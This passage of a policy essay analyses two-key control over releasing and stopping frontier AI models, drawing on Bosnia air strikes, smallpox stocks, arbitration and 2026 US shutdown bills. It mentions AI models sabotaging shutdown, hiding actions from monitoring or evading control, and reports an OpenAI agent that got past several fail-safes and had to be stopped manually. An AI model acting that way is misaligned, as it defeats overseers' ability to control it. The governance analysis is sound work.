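| Silence counts as consent | 8.8% | 16.3% |
| Silence counts as refusal | 2.8% | 43.3% |

If 5% of models are unsafe, treating silence as refusal prevents 3 wrong releases per 1,000 models but adds about 257 wrong blocks. It is the better rule only if a wrong release is more than about 86 times as bad as a wrong block. A wrong release probably isn't that bad for a minor update to a hosted model, but it may well be for weights that could help someone build a biological weapon.

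The calculation understates the harm from presumed consent, because dangerous models are likely to raise harder questions and take longer to review, so they would be overrepresented among the late cases. It also overstates the harm from presumed refusal, since Alder can apply again and may lose only a few weeks.

Under presumed consent, a developer benefits from making the review difficult. Alder could submit a huge file just before a holiday, send ten models at once, or replace the model with a new version two days before the deadline. Birch needs the review period to start only when it has the complete file and working access, and to restart after any substantial change. But if Birch alone decides when the file is complete, it can prevent the review period from ever starting.

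Unlike an open-ended block, presumed refusal closes the application. Alder then knows it has been refused and can change the model, apply again, or take the dispute to court if the contract allows. Birch can abuse this rule by rejecting an application without giving a reason. A duty to explain every refusal within a week, including refusals by silence, would make that harder.

Setting a period without saying what follows it is worse than either rule, and the American executive order does this with its thirty-day access window. The Brennan Center asks who has the final say if government testers and the developer disagree about how serious a problem is or how to fix it. The developer can legally launch, but Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026) notes that the order leaves agencies room to develop incentives for taking part.

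### One key to stop, two to start

For a hosted model, the holders can require both of them to consent before the service starts but let either one stop it. This protects against a danger that only one of them has noticed, and a mistaken stop interrupts service for some days. If each holder has the 2% yearly risk of a mistaken stop assumed earlier for each founder's kill switch, the chance of at least one mistaken stop a year is about 4% with two holders and 17% with nine.

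The right to stop a model after launch can also give its holder more bargaining power than the right to refuse the launch. By the time of a stop, customers have built the model into their own products, and Alder may owe them compensation. If Alder would owe 30 in penalties on top of losing 100, it will pay up to 130 to avoid an interruption. An even split then gives Birch 75, compared with 60 before the launch. Birch might accept a small payment for consenting to the launch and demand more once Alder depends on the model.

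The holders can limit this by allowing a stop only for stated safety reasons and banning payment for lifting it. They could also let Birch order a smaller restriction, such as disabling one function or suspending new customers, if that deals with the danger.

| What happens without agreement | Hosted deployment | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Suits a model with dangerous new abilities | Suits it |
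| Existing model keeps running | Suits most upgrades | Suits it, as long as the new weights stay locked |
| Restricted access | Suits a model that needs testing with real users | Only as a hosted trial beforehand |
| Silence means consent | Suits minor updates | Does not suit it |
| Silence means refusal | Suits major launches, if Alder can reapply quickly | Suits it |
| Either stops, both start | Suits it | Works only until publication |

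### Stop orders that lapse

A stop that lasts until both holders agree to lift it gives either one a permanent veto. If the stop instead expires after a few days unless someone confirms it, a holder can act on thin evidence without blocking the other indefinitely.

Rasser proposes such a procedure for the security review agency he wants Congress to create. Faced with a credible and acute threat, the agency would carry out an emergency review within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. Independent validation would follow, with a written determination due within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline, the order would lapse, so the burden of proof would stay with the government.

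His orders would also vary in severity. A narrow jailbreak, a way around the model's guardrails, might require only a patch and monitoring. If the model made some misuse moderately easier, the agency could narrow access and require more detailed logs. The agency would impose temporary restrictions if users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, and it would issue a full emergency order only for an acute threat to national security.

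Developers take months to test their own models, so 72 hours seems far too short. Rasser answers that the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from the pre-launch review. CAISI, which he would build on, has done more than 40 evaluations, though he puts its staff at roughly 30. His answer works better for a known type of jailbreak than for an ability that nobody tested before launch.

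A holder can abuse a lapsing order by issuing it repeatedly. Ten consecutive 72-hour orders would keep a model offline for a month. The rules could forbid a second order on the same evidence, but a determined holder can usually find new evidence. Even one order can do commercial damage if it takes effect the week a competitor launches. Publishing who issued each order and whether the reviewers confirmed it would at least reveal any pattern of abuse.

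The developer can also abuse the time limit. If Alder withholds logs or answers questions slowly, the order may lapse before the reviewers finish. The time limit should pause while Alder owes them information.

When an order lapses, a hosted service can resume. For unpublished weights, only the normal rule should return, so publishing them still needs both keys. Otherwise, Alder could publish the weights on its own after a missed deadline, and the release would be permanent.

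### Emergency overrides

Waiting for a second signature can be dangerous. Suppose an attacker has found a way to make Alder's hosted model reveal customers' data. A repair exists, but changes to the model need both signatures and nobody at Birch is answering. An override would let Alder install the repair alone.

The contract should name the people who may use the override, and their deputies, so that nobody argues about authority during an emergency. It should also list the triggers, such as an attack in progress or an attempt to copy the weights, and the actions allowed in response. These could reasonably include repairing a fault, disconnecting a server or suspending users, but not publishing the weights, because a later review could not undo that. Any change could expire after 72 hours unless Birch consented to keep it, and people who had no part in the decision would then examine the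 records.

Even narrow triggers can be abused. Alder may call a commercial problem an emergency, or bundle an upgrade that Birch had refused with an urgent repair. It could also cause the emergency by neglecting a fault until only the override can fix it. Reviewers can restore the earlier version, but by then Alder may have won the contract it wanted. The penalty should therefore take away what Alder gained and suspend its right to use the override.

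Birch can abuse the review by treating every override as a breach. Alder's staff will then hesitate when speed matters most. A named person who acted in good faith and stayed within the list should not be punished, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

### The two keys over Bosnia

The clearest record of what can happen when the holder of a second key is slow to agree comes from the war in Bosnia. In 1993 the UN Security Council declared six besieged towns, including Sarajevo and Srebrenica, to be "safe areas", and the UN had peacekeepers on the ground. The United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) recounts that on 9 August 1993 NATO, which had the aircraft, approved a dual-key arrangement for air strikes. The UN Secretary-General would authorise the first use of air power. After that, each strike needed the agreement of both the UN's force commander and NATO's commander for southern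 Europe, so either could block it.

The two organisations wanted different things from the start. NATO hoped to make the Bosnian Serb army lift the siege of Sarajevo. UN officials feared that the Serbs would take revenge on lightly armed peacekeepers scattered across Serb-held territory. In January 1994, a week after a NATO summit had threatened strikes, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali held back from ordering them. He argued that strikes would be useless without a ground offensive, which the UN was too weak to mount (Los Angeles Times, 1994).

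The threat of strikes alone could work when both holders were plainly ready to act. In February 1994 a mortar round killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market, and Boutros-Ghali asked NATO to authorise strikes. NATO gave both warring sides ten days to withdraw their heavy weapons or put them under UN control. The two sides moved many of the weapons, and shelling fell substantially for several months.

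The approval process failed its first test a month later. On 12 March a Serb tank was shelling the safe area of Bihac, close to French peacekeepers, and their commander asked for air support. No aircraft attacked, because the request took too long to pass through the UN chain of command.

NATO also used its key to block strikes. After a Serb missile brought down one of its aircraft near Gorazde in April 1994, its southern commander said he would approve no more attacks on individual tanks and guns, only on targets of wider strategic importance. In November, NATO and the UN deadlocked over Bihac. NATO was reluctant to attack without first destroying the Serb air defences in the area, but the UN commanders would not agree to such a wide attack, which they thought "tantamount to going to war with the Serbs".

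The UN and NATO had tried to improve the procedure a few weeks earlier. Under an understanding that NATO (1994) announced on 28 October, commanders would normally authorise several targets for each strike, and the Serbs would in principle get no tactical warning. But UN and NATO commanders would still decide jointly on targets and execution. In November, the UN allowed NATO to bomb the runway of an airfield that Serb aircraft were using, but not the aircraft.

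In May 1995 the UN's civilian head in the region, Yasushi Akashi, refused one request for strikes around Sarajevo and approved others later that month. The Serbs responded by seizing or trapping more than 400 UN personnel and chaining some to possible targets. Akashi then told the UN commander in Bosnia to put the safety of UN personnel ahead of the mission for the time being.

### Five days at Srebrenica

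The Serb army attacked Srebrenica on 6 July 1995. Between then and 8 July, the Dutch peacekeepers there asked for air support several times, and UN headquarters in Sarajevo turned them down. On 9 July an aide told Akashi that no request had reached his headquarters in Zagreb, which was true only because Sarajevo had not passed the requests on.

That day the UN warned the Serbs that attacking a Dutch blocking position would bring air support. On the evening of 10 July, as Serb infantry advanced, the UN command in Sarajevo passed on a new Dutch request for air support. The force commander decided to wait until morning because it was dark and the situation was confused.

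By seven the next morning the Dutch soldiers were in their bunkers expecting massive air strikes, while their superiors were waiting to hear that the attack had resumed. The next request for air support may have been delayed by half an hour because it was incomplete, on the wrong form or held up by a broken fax line. The aircraft had been in the air since six and had to return to Italy for fuel. Akashi approved air support at 12:17. The Serb flag was flying over a bakery in the town by 14:07, and two aircraft dropped two bombs at about 14:40. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages, and the UN stopped the air strikes at the Dutch defence minister's request.

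Serb forces then killed thousands of men and boys. In November 1999 more than 7,300 people from Srebrenica were still missing. By the UN's own count, people at various levels of its chain of command had refused at least three and perhaps five requests before the town fell.

RFE/RL reported that Leighton Smith, the NATO admiral who had telephoned over several days to ask for strikes, told an interviewer in 1996 that the UN had blocked them. He had an interest in blaming the other key holder, but the UN's findings largely support his account. Participants at a conference of former officials recorded by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015) also agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response.

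Turning the UN's key required approval from several levels of command. A request from Srebrenica for air support went through Tuzla and Sarajevo to the force commander and then to Akashi. If each of four levels independently approves 90% of sound requests, only about 66% get through. A company has the same problem if its safety team, legal department, chief executive and board can each veto a request.

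On 25 July NATO authorised a much broader defence of Gorazde, the next town at risk. Akashi worried that strikes would become almost automatic, but Boutros-Ghali supported NATO and transferred the UN's authority over air power to the force commander. The UN still had its key, but a civilian no longer had to approve a strike. NATO extended the arrangements to Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihac on 1 August. After another attack on a Sarajevo market that month, it began Operation Deliberate Force, a sustained bombing campaign.

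The transfer alone cannot explain the change, because the new key holder was the same general who had waited on 10 July. But by August, several governments had publicly threatened a decisive response, and the UN and NATO were agreeing in advance on what would trigger one. Faster approval might not have saved Srebrenica either, because the UN had few troops there and the Serbs held hostages.

Bosnia is better evidence about stopping an AI model than about releasing one. Because the default was no strikes, the Serb army was free to attack while the key holders disagreed. UN officials concluded that at Gorazde the Serbs had advanced in steps, pausing each time to see whether NATO would use force. Keeping a new model locked, by contrast, normally leaves the world as it was. A model that is already attacking other computers is closer to the Bosnian case, and requiring two consents to intervene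 would repeat the mistake. The hostages have no close equivalent, because a company with a key may fear losing money if it consents, but its employees are not usually in physical danger from the other side.

### The smallpox virus that nobody has destroyed

Delay has favoured those who want to keep the last samples of smallpox virus. The disease was gone by 1980, but government laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold frozen samples. According to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, the World Health Organization (WHO) first planned to destroy them in 1993, then postponed this under pressure from the United States and other developed countries.

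The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, first discussed whether to destroy the smallpox stocks in 1986. In 2007 it asked for a major review of smallpox research, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). A review commissioned by WHO concluded in 2010 that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. The United States and Russia nevertheless proposed in 2011 to keep them for five more years. Iran led the opposition, according to MyJoyOnline's *Smallpox decision deferred again*. After two days of heated debate, member states rejected the proposal and postponed the decision for three years, KFF reported.

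The opponents had apparently gained two years. But the members did not settle the matter in 2014 either, and the stocks still existed in August 2026, fifteen years after that debate. Before the Assembly's 2024 meeting, WHO's executive board noted a report on the stocks and some members asked for regular inspections, according to *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing by the People's Health Movement. Inspections make the stocks safer, but they also make another postponement easier to accept.

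Some scientists want to keep the smallpox virus to study how it evolved and how it interacts with the immune system (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). Others want to keep it because there may be unknown samples elsewhere. In 2014, workers at a laboratory in Maryland found six forgotten vials from the 1950s. Those who favour destruction answer that researchers have the full genome sequence and that manufacturers can make vaccines without the live virus.

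The virus has survived without either side winning this argument. WHO set dates that seemed to make destruction the default, but the United States and Russia, which held the stocks, had to carry it out, and members kept postponing the date. Each postponement gave those two countries what they wanted, while their opponents had to start again at the next debate. In the terms of the earlier example, the two countries could wait and lose almost nothing.

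Retention is a defensible default because it can be reversed. Members can still destroy the virus next year, but they might not be able to get it back once it is destroyed. The same reasoning favours keeping a disputed AI model locked instead of deleting it. But if Alder and Birch must both agree to delete a model, they should expect it to stay on their disks as long as either wants to keep it.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A frozen virus earns its holders no money, so they are in no hurry. A frontier model can lose much of its commercial value in a year, so a four-decade delay would amount to a refusal for any company waiting to launch one. A laboratory also has to grow more virus to share it, while an employee who can read a model's weights can copy them without anyone noticing. A stalemate over a dangerous model is therefore safe only if the weights stay secure for as long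 as the dispute lasts.

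## Letting a court, panel or chair decide

The World Health Assembly has argued about the smallpox virus for forty years, partly because no outside body can decide for it. Alder and Birch could avoid such a stalemate by agreeing beforehand to let an outsider settle their disputes. But if the outsider can authorise a release that Birch opposes, Birch no longer has a veto and must rely on the outsider's judgement for protection.

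### Which questions an outsider can answer

Experts can test the factual question of whether a model helps an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. Judges and arbitrators are used to questions about legal standards, such as whether that help amounts to a "serious risk" under the contract. Whether the model's benefits to medicine justify the risk is a policy choice. Technical or legal training doesn't entitle anyone to make that choice for the public, so it should be made by people who are accountable to the public.

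| Who decides | Best suited to | Speed | Evidence | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Legal standards and the facts they depend on | Days for a temporary order, months or years for a final one | What the parties submit or the court makes them disclose | The state, before the dispute |
| Arbitrator | Any question the contract assigns | About two weeks in an emergency, otherwise months | What the parties submit, usually in private | The parties, or an institution they name |
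| Expert panel | Technical facts | Days or weeks, if it already has access | Its own tests and the developer's files | The parties jointly, or a professional body |
| Chair with a casting vote | Any question before the board | At once | The board's papers | Whoever the contract names |
| Superior authority, such as a parent company or a president | Policy choices | Hours, if the matter is urgent | Mostly what subordinates report | Owners or voters |

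An arbitrator's power comes from the contract. Under International Chamber of Commerce rules, an emergency arbitrator has 15 days to issue an order after receiving the file. More than 170 countries have joined a 1958 convention on enforcing final awards. But an award binds only Alder and Birch. It cannot override an export ban, and the people the model might harm have no part in the case.

An expert panel can decide quickly only if the companies choose its members before a dispute starts, because afterwards each will reject the other's nominees. Courts seldom reopen an expert's finding unless the expert was dishonest or answered a different question from the one in the contract. A badly worded question in the contract can therefore bind both companies to a useless answer.

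A judge can hear secret evidence in closed session and appoint a neutral expert to help with technical disputes. Whoever decides, an order that permits publication of the weights should take effect only after a week or two, to leave time for an appeal.

### A chair who breaks ties

Suppose Alder and Birch appoint a neutral chair, as competent as they are, who votes only when they disagree. With the error rates used earlier, the result matches that of a 2-of-3 rule, with 10.4% of unsafe models released and 2.8% of safe ones blocked. When both companies had to agree to a release, the figures were 4% and 19%. If 5% of models are unsafe, the companies would disagree about 18.7% of all models, so the chair would review less than a fifth as many as a full third evaluator. But those would be the difficult cases, and the chair would probably misjudge them more often than this calculation assumes.

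If Alder appoints the chair and the chair always sides with Alder, Birch's key gives it no control. Some joint ventures rotate the chair every year. Under that arrangement, Alder could delay a disputed release until its own year, although a frontier model may have lost much of its value by then. A safer rule would let the chair break a tie over a pause or a limited hosted trial, but never over publishing the weights.

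### How the expected ruling changes a deal

A judge or arbitrator also influences disputes that never reach a hearing. In the earlier example, a release was worth $100 million to Alder and cost Birch $20 million, and Birch received $60 million in payments or safeguards under an even split of the net gain. Suppose Alder can challenge a refusal before a judge, who will allow the release with probability 0.6 and award Birch nothing. A trial costs each company $5 million.

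Alder can expect 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55 from a trial, so it will pay Birch at most 45 to settle. Birch can expect to lose 0.6 × 20 + 5 = 17 from a trial. If it settled, it would lose 20 from the release, so it will accept any payment above 3. The midpoint is 24, far less than the 60 Birch could get when its refusal was final.

With these figures, the midpoint is 60 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the judge allows the release. If p is 0.9, Birch gets only 6, which doesn't cover its loss of 20. Birch therefore has less bargaining power in every negotiation if the tribunal is known for permitting releases, and more if it is known for caution.

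The companies may still go to trial if both are overconfident. If Alder puts its chance of winning at 95%, it will offer no more than 10. If Birch thinks Alder's chance is only 5%, it will demand at least 14. Published rulings would help both companies make better predictions, but arbitration is usually private.

### Final-offer arbitration

Suppose the companies have agreed to test a model with a few vetted customers and disagree only about the trial's length, with Alder wanting two months and Birch twelve. An ordinary arbitrator can impose any length. If Birch expects the arbitrator to split the difference, it has a reason to ask for twenty months, which would raise the midpoint from seven months to eleven. It also has a reason not to make concessions before the hearing.

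In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one offer and the arbitrator must pick one. An arbitrator who thought six months was right would choose Alder's offer of two months over Birch's twelve, because two is closer to six. Birch would have won by offering nine. This gives each side a reason to make a moderate offer, which is meant to bring the offers close enough for the sides to settle.

In theory the offers still do not meet. Suppose both companies expect the arbitrator's preferred length to be normally distributed, with a mean of six months and a standard deviation of two months. If each company cares only about the average result, their best offers are about 3.5 and 8.5 months. A company that moved closer to the middle would be more likely to win but would gain less from winning.

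Major League Baseball has used final-offer arbitration for salaries since the 1970s. Well over a hundred players are eligible each season, and usually about twenty or fewer cases reach a hearing. This fits the theory, but it does not show that players and clubs would settle less often under ordinary arbitration.

In an experiment published in 1992, the economists Orley Ashenfelter, Janet Currie, Henry Farber and Matthew Spiegel changed only the arbitration procedure and kept the arbitrator's likely awards the same. Participants failed to settle at least as often under final-offer arbitration as under ordinary arbitration. They settled most often when there was no arbitrator and they lost the whole sum if they failed to agree.

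American medical billing is a more discouraging example. Since 2022, doctors and insurers have been able to take certain disputes over out-of-network bills to final-offer arbitration. The government expected about 17,000 cases a year, but the parties filed about 335,000 in roughly the first year. Health-care providers won about 77% of the decisions in the first half of 2023, a rate that would give them little reason to settle under any procedure.

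The method also suits only some disputes over AI models. If the question is whether to publish the weights at all, the two sides have no middle ground to move toward. If the offers are packages of many terms, Alder could hide a weak safeguard in an otherwise reasonable package, and the arbitrator could not correct it. If both offers are dangerous, the arbitrator still has to pick one, so the contract should at least let the arbitrator reject both and leave the model locked.

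### Anthropic's draft bill

In 2026 American lawmakers and companies proposed several ways for courts to settle disputes between developers and the government. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico obtained it in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their frontier models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

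The department could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that officials could not shut down the model themselves, even if they concluded that the risk was imminent.

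*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes two clauses that would make the department's case harder. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose comments thezvi reproduces in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. He also says the department would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe.

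The reported terms set no probability threshold. A judge might have to decide whether a 5% chance of a million deaths within a year counts as an "imminent" risk of more than 50 deaths. An expert could help estimate the probability, but deciding whether 5% is high enough to stop a model is closer to a policy choice.

### Bills that let officials act first

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House in July. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey in the meantime. A request not answered within five days would fail. The developer could also petition the federal appeals court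 in Washington within 60 days of the order, though the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

The bill applies to hosted models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. Before issuing an order, the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. This could be unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. It could also be a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. The secretary therefore could not block a launch merely because tests had shown a dangerous ability.

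Incidents during structured testing do not trigger the AI Kill Switch Act's emergency powers. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, might not have triggered them because it happened during an evaluation.

Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. The fine alone might not deter a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the model, because it would earn more than $20 million a day. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

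The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would give the emergency power to the Commerce Department. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the department could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination. PolicyRisk, summarising what appears to be the same bill, says provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final ones would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable.

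Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on another version in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that under the bill the government could block the release of certain unsafe models and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text or decided how much power to give the government. Congress then left for its pre-election break without advancing the bill.

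| Proposal | Who can stop the model first | What they must establish | Who must go to court to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's federal draft | A federal judge | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department | Present or impending catastrophic risk | The company |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | The company |
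| Senate draft | The government | That the model is unsafe (no published definition) | The company |
| Anthropic's California proposal | A state court | Imminent risk of catastrophic harm | The state attorney general |

### Why it matters who goes to court first

Delay usually hurts the party that has to sue, and that party loses if the judge remains unconvinced. Under Anthropic's draft, a model could keep running until the department persuaded a judge, while under the Kill Switch Act it could stay off until the company did so.

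Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some idea of how long a court can take. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the company sued on 9 March over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the designation 17 days later, on 26 March. The court took until September to rule on the government's full justification, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record behind the government's actions "slim". If Anthropic had challenged the June export order on the day it arrived, and a court had again taken 17 days, the ruling would have come on 29 June, one day before the department lifted the controls anyway.

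Suppose a shutdown costs a developer and its customers $10 million a day, or $170 million over 17 days. If the model might cause a disaster costing $1 billion, leaving it running is better only if the chance of that disaster during the 17 days is below 17%. For a disaster costing $100 billion, the chance would have to be below 0.17%. So if the possible harm is very large, it can make sense to stop the model first and argue afterwards, even when the evidence is weak.

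A dishonest minister who expects to lose in court can still use the same 17 days to threaten the company with $170 million of losses unless it agrees to something unrelated. The threat is much weaker if the minister has to sue first, but then an honest official also has less leverage, and a company would have less reason to accept a voluntary delay such as OpenAI's with GPT-5.6.

### Arguments for and against the bills

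Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft bill in a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody does. He wanted courts to act as quickly as they can on urgent workplace dangers. He also pointed out that the draft would let a judge stop internal use as well as a public release.

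Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, replies that workplace accidents are a poor comparison because losing control of a frontier model could be permanent. He wants the government to stop the model first, under a formal procedure that lets the company challenge the order quickly. But he concedes that covering internal use is a big improvement.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought someone who cares about safety might still limit the emergency power if they did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives it grounds for such distrust, but it also has a commercial interest in making itself harder to stop.

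The quality of the evidence may matter as much as the order of events. Under the draft, developers could choose and pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators would not need a licence. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit. The department might then have no evidence to bring to a judge. Anthropic said it was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

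CNA reports that the draft would also bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model, while Cimino said it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. These accounts seem to conflict on whether the government could issue another export order like the one in June. Hashim reports that the draft was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This could affect existing cases, since eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to bar further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the provisions on state law.

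Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that the government needs clear authority before an emergency. Lieu said AI systems were moving from answering questions to taking actions, and Moran said that development should continue but people must keep the ability to control what they build. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* offers some evidence that this ability can fail, describing a case in which an OpenAI agent got past several fail-safes and staff had to stop it manually. In that case, a legal order would have had no effect without a working switch.

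Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, doubts that officials could use the shutdown power fast enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might meet the government's standard and then stop improving. His objection about speed is even stronger against a procedure that needs a judge's approval first, but weaker against a requirement that developers maintain their own shutdown controls, which they could use without waiting for an order.

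### Anthropic's letter to California

On 15 October, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom proposing that independent evaluators report dangers to California's attorney general. If the attorney general concluded that a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, they could ask a court to suspend its use or further development, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026).

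The letter's proposal would address evaluator shopping better than the federal draft. Developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying evaluators directly. The state would rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and their record of finding risks. It could then require each developer to use at least one highly rated evaluator, or assign evaluators by lottery or rotation. Fear of a low rating could still make evaluators cautious about contradicting the state, so the people who rate them should not be the ones who bring cases against developers.

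The two proposals also conflict. If Congress passed the leaked draft unchanged, its restrictions on state courts could cancel the power Anthropic was asking California to create. Cimino said the revised draft would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. That change would not settle whether a state court could order a shutdown.

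Reports differ on what Anthropic's letter said about kill switches. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* says the company opposed requiring developers to build them for whole models. Infobae says it supported the ability to shut models down quickly but warned against a law that dealt only with shutdown. Both describe a preference for narrower measures, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer. A court could order these too, and a judge unsure about the danger may be more willing to restrict one function than to shut down a whole service.

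OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations on 20 October, according to Rozen in *Anthropic fait savoir au gouverneur de Californie*. Infobae reports that OpenAI supported shutdown controls and independent auditors inside companies but did not propose letting a government block a model.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause on artificial general intelligence

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to have an expert panel decide whether OpenAI had built AGI, a question on which a great deal of money depended. Their partnership had a joint board that reviewed releases and a clause about what would happen if OpenAI built AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which OpenAI's charter defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Originally, OpenAI's own board would decide when the company had built it.

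OpenAI could therefore limit Microsoft's rights by making a declaration, and it had a financial reason to make one early. Microsoft had an equally strong reason to dispute it. A 2023 revision reportedly added another test, whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, and required Microsoft to agree that OpenAI had met it. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but they depend on prices and competition as well as on a model's abilities.

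In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also made less depend on the panel's decision by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or how they would choose its members.

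OpenAI and Microsoft removed the clause in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, subject to a cap, would continue until 2030 regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieved. The panel arrangement had lasted six months, and there is no public record of a ruling.

The charter's definition would have made a ruling difficult. Suppose a system outperforms people at 60% of desk work, measured by pay, but cannot do physical work, and each kind of work accounts for half of all pay. The system has reached AGI if only desk work counts, but not if all work counts, because it then outperforms people at only 30%. The panel could have measured the 60%, but expertise in AI would not have helped it decide which kinds of work to include. Its choice would have moved large sums from one company to the other, so each company would have tried to appoint experts who shared its reading.

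The panel never publicly ruled, so its history does not prove that such panels fail. The companies may have dropped the clause for commercial reasons, since OpenAI also wanted more freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. But they did replace a disputed definition with a date, which no panel has to interpret. Under Forethought's draft treaty, an expert committee would decide much the same question about AGI, and the timetable for permanent voting rules would depend on its answer.

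Alder and Birch could ask a panel a narrower question. They might agree that a model stays locked if, with its safeguards removed, it raises untrained people's success rate on a specified laboratory task by more than ten percentage points. Experts could run that test and report the result. The companies would have already made the policy choice by choosing the task and the threshold, before either knew whether its next model would exceed it. They would still have to update the test as models and methods changed, and if every update needed both companies' consent, either could keep an outdated test in force.

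## Changing the holders or ending the arrangement

Alder and Birch may need to update the expert test and other terms of their contract as models improve. They need a way to change the contract, and eventually end it, without letting either company remove the other's key.

### Amending the terms

By default, American partnership law lets a majority of partners decide ordinary matters but requires all of them to consent to amending the partnership agreement. *Shotguns and Deadlocks* (Landeo and Spier, 2013), a study of how business partners separate, sets out these rules.

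Suppose Alder, Birch and an outside evaluator decide on releases by a 2-of-3 rule. If two of them could also amend the contract, Alder and the evaluator could vote to take away Birch's key. Requiring all three to agree protects Birch, but also blocks more good changes. If each holder independently accepts 90% of sound amendments, all three accept 73% of them. With nine holders, unanimity would pass only 39%, while requiring eight of nine would pass 77%. A large group may therefore do better with a high threshold short of unanimity.

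The high threshold must also apply to the amendment rule itself. Suppose eight of nine holders must agree to amend the contract, but only six must agree to change that threshold. Six holders could lower the threshold to six and then amend whatever they like. Definitions need the same protection, because a majority could otherwise remove most of the veto's effect by redefining "deployment" to exclude trials with a million users.

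The holders could make it easier to tighten the rules than to loosen them. Any two of the three could add a safeguard for 90 days, after which it would lapse unless all three confirmed it. Without that limit, Birch and the evaluator could keep raising the standard until Alder could not meet it. A change that loosens the rules could take effect only after a delay, and not for a model already under review. Otherwise, a developer whose model is failing a test could get the test changed before the review ends.

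A review date requires the holders to reconsider the terms but leaves the terms in force, whereas an expiry date ends them. Expiry can make sense, because a model that was dangerous in 2026 may be weaker than freely available ones by 2029. But if both companies may use the weights as they like once the contract expires, a company that wants to publish them only has to wait. The contract should say that the weights stay locked after expiry until the holders agree on new terms or an evaluator finds that equally capable weights are already public. Forethought's draft treaty has no such fallback.

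### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

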